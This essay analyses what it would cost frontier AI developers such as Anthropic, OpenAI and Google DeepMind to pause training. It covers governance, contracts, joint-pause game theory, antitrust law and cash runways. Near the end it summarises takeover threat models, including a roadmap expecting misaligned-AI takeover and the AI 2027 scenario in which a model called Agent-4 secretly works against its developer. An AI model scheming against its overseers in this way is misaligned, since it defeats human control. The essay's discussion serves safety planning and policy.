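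Anthropic's founders have already given up some business. The Straits Times reports that they limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at hacking, and chose not to build image and video generators. But Anthropic says not building the generators freed computing power for research as well as safety, so that choice probably also helped the company compete. Both decisions are little evidence of whether the founders would accept a six-month pause.

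The objection to this arrangement is that the same few people can also refuse a pause or end one early. The Los Angeles Times writes that shareholders can do "nothing" if Anthropic's managers are not up to the task. It compares the company's stated purpose to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", which did not stop regulators from later accusing Google of breaching its users' privacy.

Shareholders sometimes want more caution than the founder does. Activist investors tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted, and Zuckerberg's votes protected him from them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times.

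Seven founders are somewhat better than one, because Amodei needs three of the others to agree with him. But they have worked together since before they left OpenAI in 2020, they run the same company, and each has shares worth more than $20 billion. They are unlikely to split over a pause unless the evidence is very clear, so they offer much less independent judgment than seven outside directors would.

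Without the Class F share, three of Anthropic's seven directors would answer mainly to outside investors, most of whom would probably want a long pause to end. The share therefore makes a pause more secure if the founders support it, but it does nothing to make them start one. If the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help, the share may also weaken the Trust, which is the only other body that could start a pause.

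On balance, founder control protects a pause well at Anthropic once the founders have chosen one. It is riskier at Meta and xAI, because no trust or foundation can push Zuckerberg or Musk towards a pause he doesn't want.

A company that wants this protection has to set it up early. Investors may pay less for the shares, but they know the terms when they buy. Axios expected some to discount Anthropic merely for being a public benefit corporation (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to strengthen its founders' control seven years after listing, and a Delaware court blocked the plan. The court has since allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate review (Rutz, *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*, 2026).

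Meta is in a similar dispute even though Zuckerberg already has a majority of the votes. The company wants to issue non-voting shares, which would let him sell stock without losing control, and shareholders have filed ten lawsuits. Meta has agreed not to issue the shares before the end of a trial that starts in April 2027. The delay holds up a planned $60 billion share sale to help pay for its AI investments, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

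Changing who controls a company during a pause could take longer than the pause and might stop the company from raising money when it most needs the money. OpenAI still has time to settle these questions before it lists in 2027, including whether its safety committee can stop a training run as well as a release.

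## Which promises and contracts would make a pause easier to keep?

Promising to pause is easy for a company that doesn't yet have a model worth holding back. By the time the promise applies, the company may have a model worth billions, and the people who have to keep the promise will lose money by keeping it. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out.

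Anthropic first promised to pause in September 2023, when it was a small business. Its annualized revenue was about $100 million at the end of that year. In the summer of 2026 it took in more than $100 million a day.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's promise to pause was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling catastrophic risks. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards Anthropic needed before it could go further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

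The pledge always had an exception, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

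Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. The main reason it gives is a collective action problem: if a careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic (2026) also explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that they were safe but didn't prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and newer models are out before such trials finish. Some safeguards for later thresholds were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the strictest level of protection against state hackers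 "currently not possible". The company also mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. Any company that tests its own models under such a pledge has the same incentive.

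According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. Breaking a public pledge would have embarrassed Anthropic, so they thought dropping it made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see the new policy more favourably, partly because they had never really expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

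Anthropic's collective action argument is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A rival can overtake a company that stops for a year, but Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training for weeks in 2026 without visibly losing customers. Anthropic could have kept a smaller pledge, such as stopping for up to 60 days whenever its safeguards fell short.

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, but only for extremely capable models, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match.

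Under the lead condition, a pause shrinks the lead that the commitment depends on. If Anthropic is four months ahead and considers two months a significant lead, its commitment ends after two months, whether or not the model is safe.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The chief executive can cite this if investors object, but it doesn't oblige him to pause.

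### Is "as long as is necessary" a commitment?

Amodei promised on listing day to take as long as safety required. He then added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," Hindustan Times reported. But thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in whether or not other companies do, while it considers other pacing measures no good unless the whole industry takes part.

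These positions are usually compatible. Amodei was talking about the safety of Anthropic's own models, while the prospectus is about how fast the whole field moves. A company can hold back a model it doesn't trust and still refuse to slow down just because AI in general is advancing too quickly.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But Anthropic argues in its own policy that stopping alone could make the world less safe, and it declines to commit to doing so. The promise and the policy conflict if Anthropic can't make its next model safe and its rivals won't wait, because the promise would require Anthropic to stop for as long as the problem lasted.

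Nobody outside the company could easily hold him to this. Anthropic decides for itself when it is confident, and American courts usually treat such general assurances as too vague for shareholders to sue over.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down more than its prospectus suggested it would. On 30 November, Amodei said the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its behaviour, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing.

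Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay. The company's position had changed considerably in less than three months. In September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only thing Anthropic was promising to do alone was to let others watch it.

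Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". If every later product also arrives six weeks late, revenue in a later quarter will be about 8% lower than without the delays if revenue grows 20% a quarter, and about 16% lower if it grows 45%. That is a real sacrifice, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it still couldn't trust the model after six months. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

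### Contracts and reserves

A company can make a promise to pause easier to keep by reducing what it would lose during the pause. The table lists some ways to do this. "Untried" means that no developer is publicly known to have used the arrangement for a pause, although private contracts may include it.

| Arrangement | Cost it reduces | Who pays | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention grants | Resignations | Shareholders | Common in hiring wars; untried for a pause |
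| Reassignment to safety work | Idle staff, resignations | The company, through later products | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Right to defer or resell computing | Bills for unused chips | Suppliers, who would charge for it | Untried |
| Locked cash reserve | Running out of money | Shareholders | Untried |
| Terms agreed with investors and lenders | Missed instalments, default | Investors and lenders | Untried |
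| Longer customer contracts | Lost sales | The company, through discounts | Common; untried for a pause |
| Outside check before restarting | Doubt about when the pause will end | The company | Partly in place since 2026 |

A retention grant gives employees extra shares or cash if they stay until a certain date. In August 2025, while Meta was recruiting aggressively, OpenAI reportedly gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, spread over two years. Giving $10 million each to the 100 people a company most needs for a restart would cost $1 billion, or less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value at its listing.

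A retention grant for staff should vest on a fixed date. If it vested when training resumed or the next model came out, the people best placed to judge whether the model was safe would be paid to end the pause. The grant should also be worth a fixed amount of money, because a pause can lower the share price. Cruise reportedly cut the value of its employees' shares by more than half after its accident. The grant can still fail if a rival pays a signing bonus of the same size, and it won't keep someone who leaves because she thinks the company is reckless.

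Reassignment gives people useful work during the pause. Anthropic moved product engineers in the summer and has recently transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from RL, pretraining and the teams that run its models for customers. Mynavi News reports that the company is moving more than 100 others. But managers can call everyone back as soon as a competitor releases something impressive. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. This would make the transfers harder to reverse and cost much less than a promise to stop training.

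An AI developer could ask for computing contracts modeled on the gas industry's "take-or-pay" contracts. Under these, a buyer pays for a minimum amount of gas even if it doesn't need it, but often has the right to collect the unused gas later. Suppose Anthropic deferred 25% of its committed computing payments for six months. At the average of $17.7 billion a quarter for the year to September 2027, that would free about $8.9 billion. Paying the money back after two years at 9% annual interest would add about $1.7 billion in interest.

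Unlike a gas company, which can leave unused gas in the ground and sell it later, a computing supplier loses any computing time it doesn't sell. It would therefore let a developer defer its purchases only if it could find another customer or charge a high price. Another customer looked easy to find in the autumn of 2026. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Resale rights would let the developer find the replacement customer itself. Amazon has long let ordinary cloud customers resell some of the capacity they reserve, though on a far smaller scale.

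Anthropic could easily set up a cash reserve, since it has several times the roughly $29 billion that a six-month pause with halved revenue would use up. But nothing stops it from spending that money on more chips before a pause. The board could set a minimum balance that Anthropic could go below only during a pause or with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent. American nuclear plant owners keep money for dismantling their reactors in trusts and can't spend it on anything else, but the law requires them to do so.

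Shareholders would pay for the reserve by earning less on the money. If they require a 15% annual return and the cash earns 4%, holding $29 billion would cost them about $3.2 billion a year. The reserve would have to be legally separate from the company's other money, or lenders could seize it after a default.

Investors and lenders could agree in advance that a safety pause postpones every deadline by the length of the pause. If an investor's next instalment depended on the company reaching a target by June, a three-month pause would move that deadline to September. A lender could also suspend its revenue tests during the pause. OpenAI once warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", which prepared them for disappointment but gave the company no specific right to delay anything.

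Investors would worry that a company might call an ordinary commercial failure a safety pause. They would probably limit how many months a pause could last and require independent confirmation that safety was the reason for it. OpenAI and Microsoft set a precedent for this kind of outside check in October 2025, when they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Such an announcement would affect Microsoft's rights under their contract.

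Longer customer contracts would protect revenue during a pause, but the discounts could be expensive. Suppose a company earns $17 billion a quarter and persuades half its customers to commit for a year in return for a 10% discount. In a normal quarter, the discount costs it $0.85 billion. In a pause that would otherwise halve revenue to $8.5 billion, it earns $7.65 billion from the committed customers and $4.25 billion from the others, which is $3.4 billion more than it would have earned without the contracts. On these numbers, the discount pays for itself only if the company spends more than a fifth of its time paused. Even if it doesn't, the contracts might be worth having because they make ordinary planning easier. Customers may also insist on a right to leave if the model falls behind its competitors, which would remove the protection when the company most needed it.

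### Who decides that a pause can end?

If a company alone decides when its model is safe enough, outsiders can suspect it of restarting too early or of hiding a technical failure. Published criteria for restarting, and an independent check that they have been met, would reduce some of this suspicion. They might also calm investors and staff, who would at least know what the company was waiting for.

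Anthropic has started to build such a check. Its embedded evaluators are supposed to get desks, badges and company computers, and to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae. The company can remove sensitive information, but it can't remove findings just because it dislikes them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under a change Anthropic made in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

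Critics question how independent the evaluators are. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

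The evaluators verify and report, and Anthropic can restart without their approval. Before it decides in January whether to begin pretraining, Anthropic could ask them to publish their own view. It could still disagree, but it would have to do so openly.

The criteria are hard to choose. Anthropic dropped its old lists of required safeguards because it found them too rigid, and now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether an argument is strong. A company could set a few precise tests, such as whether teams of attacking AI agents can break out of its research systems, and leave the rest to the evaluators' judgement.

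### How a joint pause changes the costs

If several developers pause together, customers can't switch to a much better model elsewhere, and researchers can't leave to join a rival's next big training run. Suppose two companies, A and B, are each considering a six-month pause. The numbers below are invented, except for $26 billion, which is the earlier estimate of what two quarters of flat sales would cost Anthropic.

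- A company that pauses alone loses $26 billion, and its rival gains $10 billion from the customers who switch.
- If both pause, each loses $6 billion because growth slows.
- Each company values the reduced danger at $15 billion if both pause and $5 billion if only one does.

Adding these up gives the following results, in billions of dollars.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A +9, B +9 | A −21, B +15 |
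| A continues | A +15, B −21 | A 0, B 0 |

Company A does better by continuing, whether or not Company B pauses. If B pauses, A gets 15 by continuing and 9 by pausing. If B continues, A gets nothing by continuing and loses 21 by pausing. The same is true of B, so both continue and get nothing, although they would have had 9 each if both had paused.

The result depends on how dangerous the companies think the next models are. If each values the reduced danger from a joint pause at less than $6 billion, neither will want to pause, even if the other does.

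Inspection can change the outcome even without a fine. Suppose gains and losses build up evenly over the six months, and evaluators discover after one month that A is still training. B then resumes, and A's gain stops at $2.5 billion, less than the $9 billion it would have made by pausing honestly. B loses $3.5 billion instead of the $21 billion it would have lost over the full six months. With these numbers, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than about three and a half months.

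Companies have less reason to keep to a pause near its end, because they have little future cooperation left to lose. In the final month, a company may restart early, and a rival that expects this may restart even earlier. Evaluators would have to watch most closely just before the planned restart.

Embedded evaluators matter more in a joint pause than in a voluntary pause by one company. In his September essay, Amodei called evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment.

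### Schemes for pausing together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They study the problem and resume only after meeting agreed safety standards. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a formal agreement, a single auditor for all the companies, or a law.

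A developer that finds a danger has much less to fear from reporting it under this scheme, because the report also stops its rivals. But a trailing company would gain the most from a pause and might exaggerate a problem to get one. A leading company might test less thoroughly. A shared auditor would reduce both problems if the companies couldn't choose which models to show it.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If a leading company had such a promise from its closest rival, it could slow down without that rival overtaking it.

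However, OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it left the details to be negotiated case by case. It isn't known to have used the clause. The most similar event was its board's brief discussion of a merger with Anthropic in 2023, which arose from Altman's dismissal, not the charter.

In September 2026, a joint pause briefly seemed close. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other developers, though he admitted that some might refuse, according to Siddiqui. He then suggested in an interview with Fortune that the leading companies might soon announce a safety agreement that could slow development, The Free Press Journal reported. The same week, Amodei published an essay saying that companies should set voluntary standards together without waiting for new laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps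 to pace AI development*.

The steps that followed were more modest. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, and the White House accord in late September encouraged similar steps across the industry. According to Outlook India, Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

Musk's version, a joint release hold, would be the easiest to check, because everyone can see what a company sells. But it would let companies keep using their newest models to build the next ones, the danger that worries Amodei most. Amodei's 14-day waiting period addresses that danger directly, but only someone inside a company could tell whether the company was complying.

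### Would a joint pause be legal?

Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight. Serious violations can be crimes, and customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

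Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In 1969 the Justice Department challenged an alleged agreement to slow technology, accusing the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial.

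EU law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $3.5 billion, based on its revenue over the year to September 2026. To defend an agreement to pause, AI companies would have to prove that it benefits consumers and restricts competition no more than necessary.

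A developer can always decide on its own to pause and say so publicly. Sharing research on how to contain models is much easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing not to start training runs before a certain date. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects and standards bodies some protection, which Holland & Knight considers only partial. The act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project, and restricting that research is the main purpose of a pause.

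The companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, though its answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits. The government could also sponsor the agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow an approved voluntary plan. It did this for medical supplies during the pandemic, but lawyers might dispute whether slowing AI counts as national defence.

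Amodei wants the government to make it legal for companies to coordinate, but critics on the left and right distrust the idea. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel and protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that keeps customers from leaving during a pause also lets members keep prices high. An exemption could reduce this risk by covering only training and release dates, banning discussion of prices and expiring after a few months.

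A law that applied to all developers would make a private agreement unnecessary. Amodei has proposed that Congress require developers to wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Such a pause would not be voluntary, but no company would lose customers to a domestic rival by obeying.

### What if some developers stay out?

A joint pause keeps its members from losing business to each other, but they can still lose it to developers who don't join. In the example with two companies, suppose a third developer stays out and attracts half the business that a company pausing alone would have lost. Each member's loss rises from $6 billion to $16 billion. If the outsider's models also reduce the pause's safety value from $15 billion to $10 billion, each member ends up $6 billion worse off than if nobody had paused.

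Google could be that outsider. It released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was holding back. Google could take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it can afford to hire their researchers.

Chinese developers are further behind but harder to include. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of them. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-month pause by every American company would use up between half and all of that lead. Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Amodei proposes restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement with its government. The restrictions might protect the lead for a while but could also make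 an agreement harder to reach.

In the 1970s, biologists jointly paused some recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, which they discussed at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Homeland Security Newswire points out that the biologists were scientific rivals, and that commercial rivals rarely show such restraint. The biologists also had no paying customers to lose during the pause.

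Members could agree to resume if an outside developer came within, say, two months of their best model. That would make joining less risky, but would also let any outside developer end the pause by catching up. Independent evaluators would have to measure the gap, since a member that wanted to restart would have a reason to overstate the other developer's progress.

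## How long a pause do these costs allow?

Any large developer could withstand a few weeks without training while its products stay on sale. A company that went three to six months without a new frontier model would probably lose its lead and some of its customers, but it would survive. If it paused alone for a year, it would be well behind its rivals. Anthropic and Google would still have plenty of money by then, but OpenAI might not.

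A pause can last until the company loses something it can't quickly get back. That happens when sales start to fall, when too few staff are left to restart a large training run, or when the company can't pay its bills, whichever comes first.

| Clock | When it runs out | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3–6 months after the last new model | Partly measured, from falling prices and the gap to open models |
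| Key staff | 2–9 months | A guess |
| Anthropic's cash | 2–4 years | Calculated from its accounts and contracts |
| OpenAI's cash | Less than 2 years if revenue halves | Calculated from a press report of its own forecast |
| OpenAI's need for new investors | 6–12 months | A guess based on the cash estimate |
| A rich parent company's patience | 1–2 years | A guess based mainly on GM and Cruise |
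| The board's support | Anywhere from days to indefinitely | No useful estimate |

The range for OpenAI's investors assumes the company wants to keep about a year of cash, so it has to start raising money long before it runs out. The staff range has the least evidence behind it of any in the table. Groups of researchers have left other companies within days of each other, but people may also wait months for their next shares to vest, and nobody has observed a long pause at a frontier developer.

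Most of these time limits are measured from the start of the pause. The limit for keeping customers is measured from the company's last release, so a company that has just launched a good model has more time. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. On this estimate, its sales would start to fall between early February and early May 2027 if it released nothing better.

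### Which clock runs out first?

| Company | A few weeks without training | 3–6 months without a new frontier model | A year without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, under founder control (Anthropic) | None | Customers, with key staff close behind | Customers, then key staff |
| Private, under a foundation (OpenAI) | None | Customers, with key staff close behind | Customers, then key staff and new funding |
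| Part of a profitable group (Google DeepMind) | None | Key staff | Key staff, then perhaps the parent's patience |

A pause of a few weeks is too short to reach any of these time limits unless the board and the chief executive disagree about it. It still uses up part of the company's lead. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a few months means three, Anthropic's six-week delay uses nearly half of the lead, and a second six-week delay would use almost all the rest.

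The best evidence on a pause of several months comes from a release hold. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei said Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. But its quarterly revenue grew by 131% and then 144% in the first half of the year, so the hold didn't drive customers away.

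Anthropic was selling other new models in the meantime, including Opus 4.7, and demand for its coding tools was growing fast. A company that released nothing would do worse. Some of the cost may also have come later, since growth slowed in the summer, after competitors had time to catch up.

Money would hardly be an issue for Anthropic during a complete stop of three to six months. Six months at half its usual revenue would use about an eighth of its cash, and shareholders couldn't outvote the founders. Keeping staff is a bigger worry, because if Anthropic extends its current delay beyond January into the spring, it will overlap with the months when many employees can first sell a large part of their shares.

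OpenAI would lose customers about as quickly. It may find it easier to keep staff because it has more control over when they can sell shares, but it would have to think about its next funding round much sooner. A six-month pause might therefore end because OpenAI's managers wanted to show investors a new model before asking them for money.

DeepMind's customers could leave just as fast, but Google could easily bear the loss. DeepMind's researchers are harder to replace. It was already having trouble keeping them without a pause, and those who want to train large models can find jobs elsewhere. Although DeepMind has the most money behind it, it has the least control over how long it can wait, because Alphabet's chief executive could end the pause at any time.

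A company that paused alone for a year would almost certainly have lost its lead by the end. Anthropic would still have most of its cash, but it would be behind its competitors, with a computing bill that only a leader's revenue could cover. OpenAI would probably have to raise money partway through, from investors who could see it falling behind. Google could easily pay for a year's pause, if it were more patient than GM was with Cruise.

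### How much does the lead change the answer?

If its rivals keep to their current pace, a company that is nine months ahead can pause for six months and still have the best model. A company that is four months ahead would be two months behind after the same pause.

The size of a lead is hard to measure, partly because it depends on when one starts counting. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos but four months after the public could use it. The difference may help explain why Epoch AI puts open models about four months behind closed ones while Amodei puts Chinese developers 6–12 months behind American ones. However, this is one example and covers only one skill.

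Leads also shrink when research speeds up. Tech Trenches reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October and found that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a rival four months behind speeds up by the same amount, it can close the gap in about two months, or in 1.3 to 3.1 months across METR's range. A company that planned its pause around last year's estimate of its lead could lose that lead halfway through.

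### A joint pause

When several developers pause together, the relevant lead is over the best developer outside the agreement. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote in September that other companies would find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, those two could give each other several months by pausing together. But Google kept releasing frontier models that autumn, which suggests a pause without it would gain them much less time.

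If every American developer joined, the nearest competitors would be Chinese developers and open models, and the pause might last four to 12 months before customers began to leave. Staff would have fewer attractive places to go. Money would then matter more, at least for OpenAI, which might need new investors before an outsider caught up. Those investors might be more patient than in a solo pause, because no American competitor would be taking OpenAI's customers.

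Such an agreement doesn't look close. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's call for pacing, but Alberto points out that Trump rejected it and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Companies can also get some of the benefit of an agreement without one if their rivals happen to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved enough of the safety problem to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's pauses that year may have offset much of Anthropic's six weeks, although neither company could have counted on that.

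### Does it help if the public knows the reason?

Investors and staff will probably be more patient if the company gives a specific reason for the pause, because they can then judge whether it is making progress. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 in October that it was delaying pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the model against theft, and investors still rushed to buy the shares. When the delay made headlines on 30 November, the shares rose by about 7%, though Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy.

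Anthropic used its pause to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. It could also point to this result, while OpenAI's directors had no comparable result to show their staff when they dismissed Altman in 2023.

A credible reason for the pause might keep staff and investors for a few more weeks or months, though that is a guess. It would not slow rivals. If the reason is a problem that also affects models already on sale, publishing it could make customers leave at once. The most useful reason for the company would be a danger that its competitors' models share, because governments or customers might then press the whole industry to stop.

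### What have others estimated?

Most published plans treat the leading company's lead over its competitors as the limit on how long it can pause, and include much less about money. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published plans for dealing with misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The plans are for different levels of political support for slowing down. In Plan C, the government does little, but the leading company is willing to spend some months of its lead on safety.

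Greenblatt and a co-author later worked out Plan C in a roadmap, which they describe as a very rough draft. According to a summary, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the plan assumes that the leading company is 1–12 months ahead and that its managers will accept major sacrifices, including slowing down for several months. They wait to pause until AI can automate both AI research and safety research, because the AI can then do much more safety work in the time available. The company uses most of its lead for this pause and keeps the rest for afterwards.

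The roadmap doesn't treat money as the limit. Its plan also depends less on staff than a pause in 2026 would, because AI does much of the research and the bottleneck is how quickly people can understand and check it. The roadmap still describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the plan's most likely outcome. A company may therefore need a much longer pause than it can afford.

They also consider a more drastic choice, which they call "self immolation". The leading company stops improving its models, lets its rivals overtake it, and puts everything into safety research that it can hand to whoever gets ahead. They doubt any chief executive would agree. Redwood Research's *planning for extreme ai risks* includes a similar option for an imaginary developer called Magma. It also lists a long pause (for example, more than four months) as a possible outcome, but only if several developers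 coordinate.

The best-known fictional version is the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025). In it, the domestic rivals of a leading American company, OpenBrain, start out 3–9 months behind. By autumn 2027 a Chinese developer, DeepCent, is only two months behind. OpenBrain then finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against it, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

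OpenBrain continues its research in this ending, so the ending is closer to pacing than to a pause. The company brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and builds a more transparent model that speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and $40 billion of computing costs, so it needs outside money. The real Anthropic alone took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of that year. In the story, though, the argument over slowing down is about OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, not revenue. Resignations wouldn't matter much either, because most of OpenBrain's human employees can no longer contribute usefully by the middle of 2027. The White House also has a plan to take computing power from other American companies and give it to OpenBrain. A real company pausing alone couldn't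 rely on any of these conditions.

Amodei hopes for a much longer delay. In his September essay, according to The Indian Express, he wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it allowed "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He had in mind a coordinated slowdown, not a solo pause, so customers and researchers would have few faster alternatives.

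Developers can also gain an extra year by slowing down rather than stopping. If those critical levels are two years away at the current pace, working at two-thirds of that pace would be enough. After the first year, each developer would be about four months behind where it would otherwise have been. A company whose revenue depends on new models and would have grown by 20% a quarter would then have about 22% less revenue than without the slowdown. If the critical levels are only a year away, developers would have to work at half speed to gain the same time.

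### Do companies exaggerate the cost?

The case against a long solo pause is that a careful company gives up its influence when it falls behind. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. In that case, Anthropic would lower the odds for everyone by stopping for good.

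A temporary pause is a different bet, because the company uses the time to make its own model safer. Suppose the pause raises the odds from 80% to 90% if Anthropic still gets there first, and that it would certainly have got there first without pausing. If *q* is its chance of staying in front after the pause, the pause is worthwhile when:

0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8

This is true when *q* is more than two-thirds. The 90% is invented, but the example shows why people who share the same fears can disagree about how long to pause. A six-week pause probably leaves a leader with better than a two-thirds chance of staying ahead, but a one-year pause almost certainly doesn't.

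Critics reply that the companies are very rich and have several reasons to make pausing sound ruinous. Anthropic's revenue rose sharply while it held Mythos back, it has enough cash to last for years, and its shares rose on news of its latest delay. Thezvi thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China that Amodei's main objection to a pause is weaker than he suggests.

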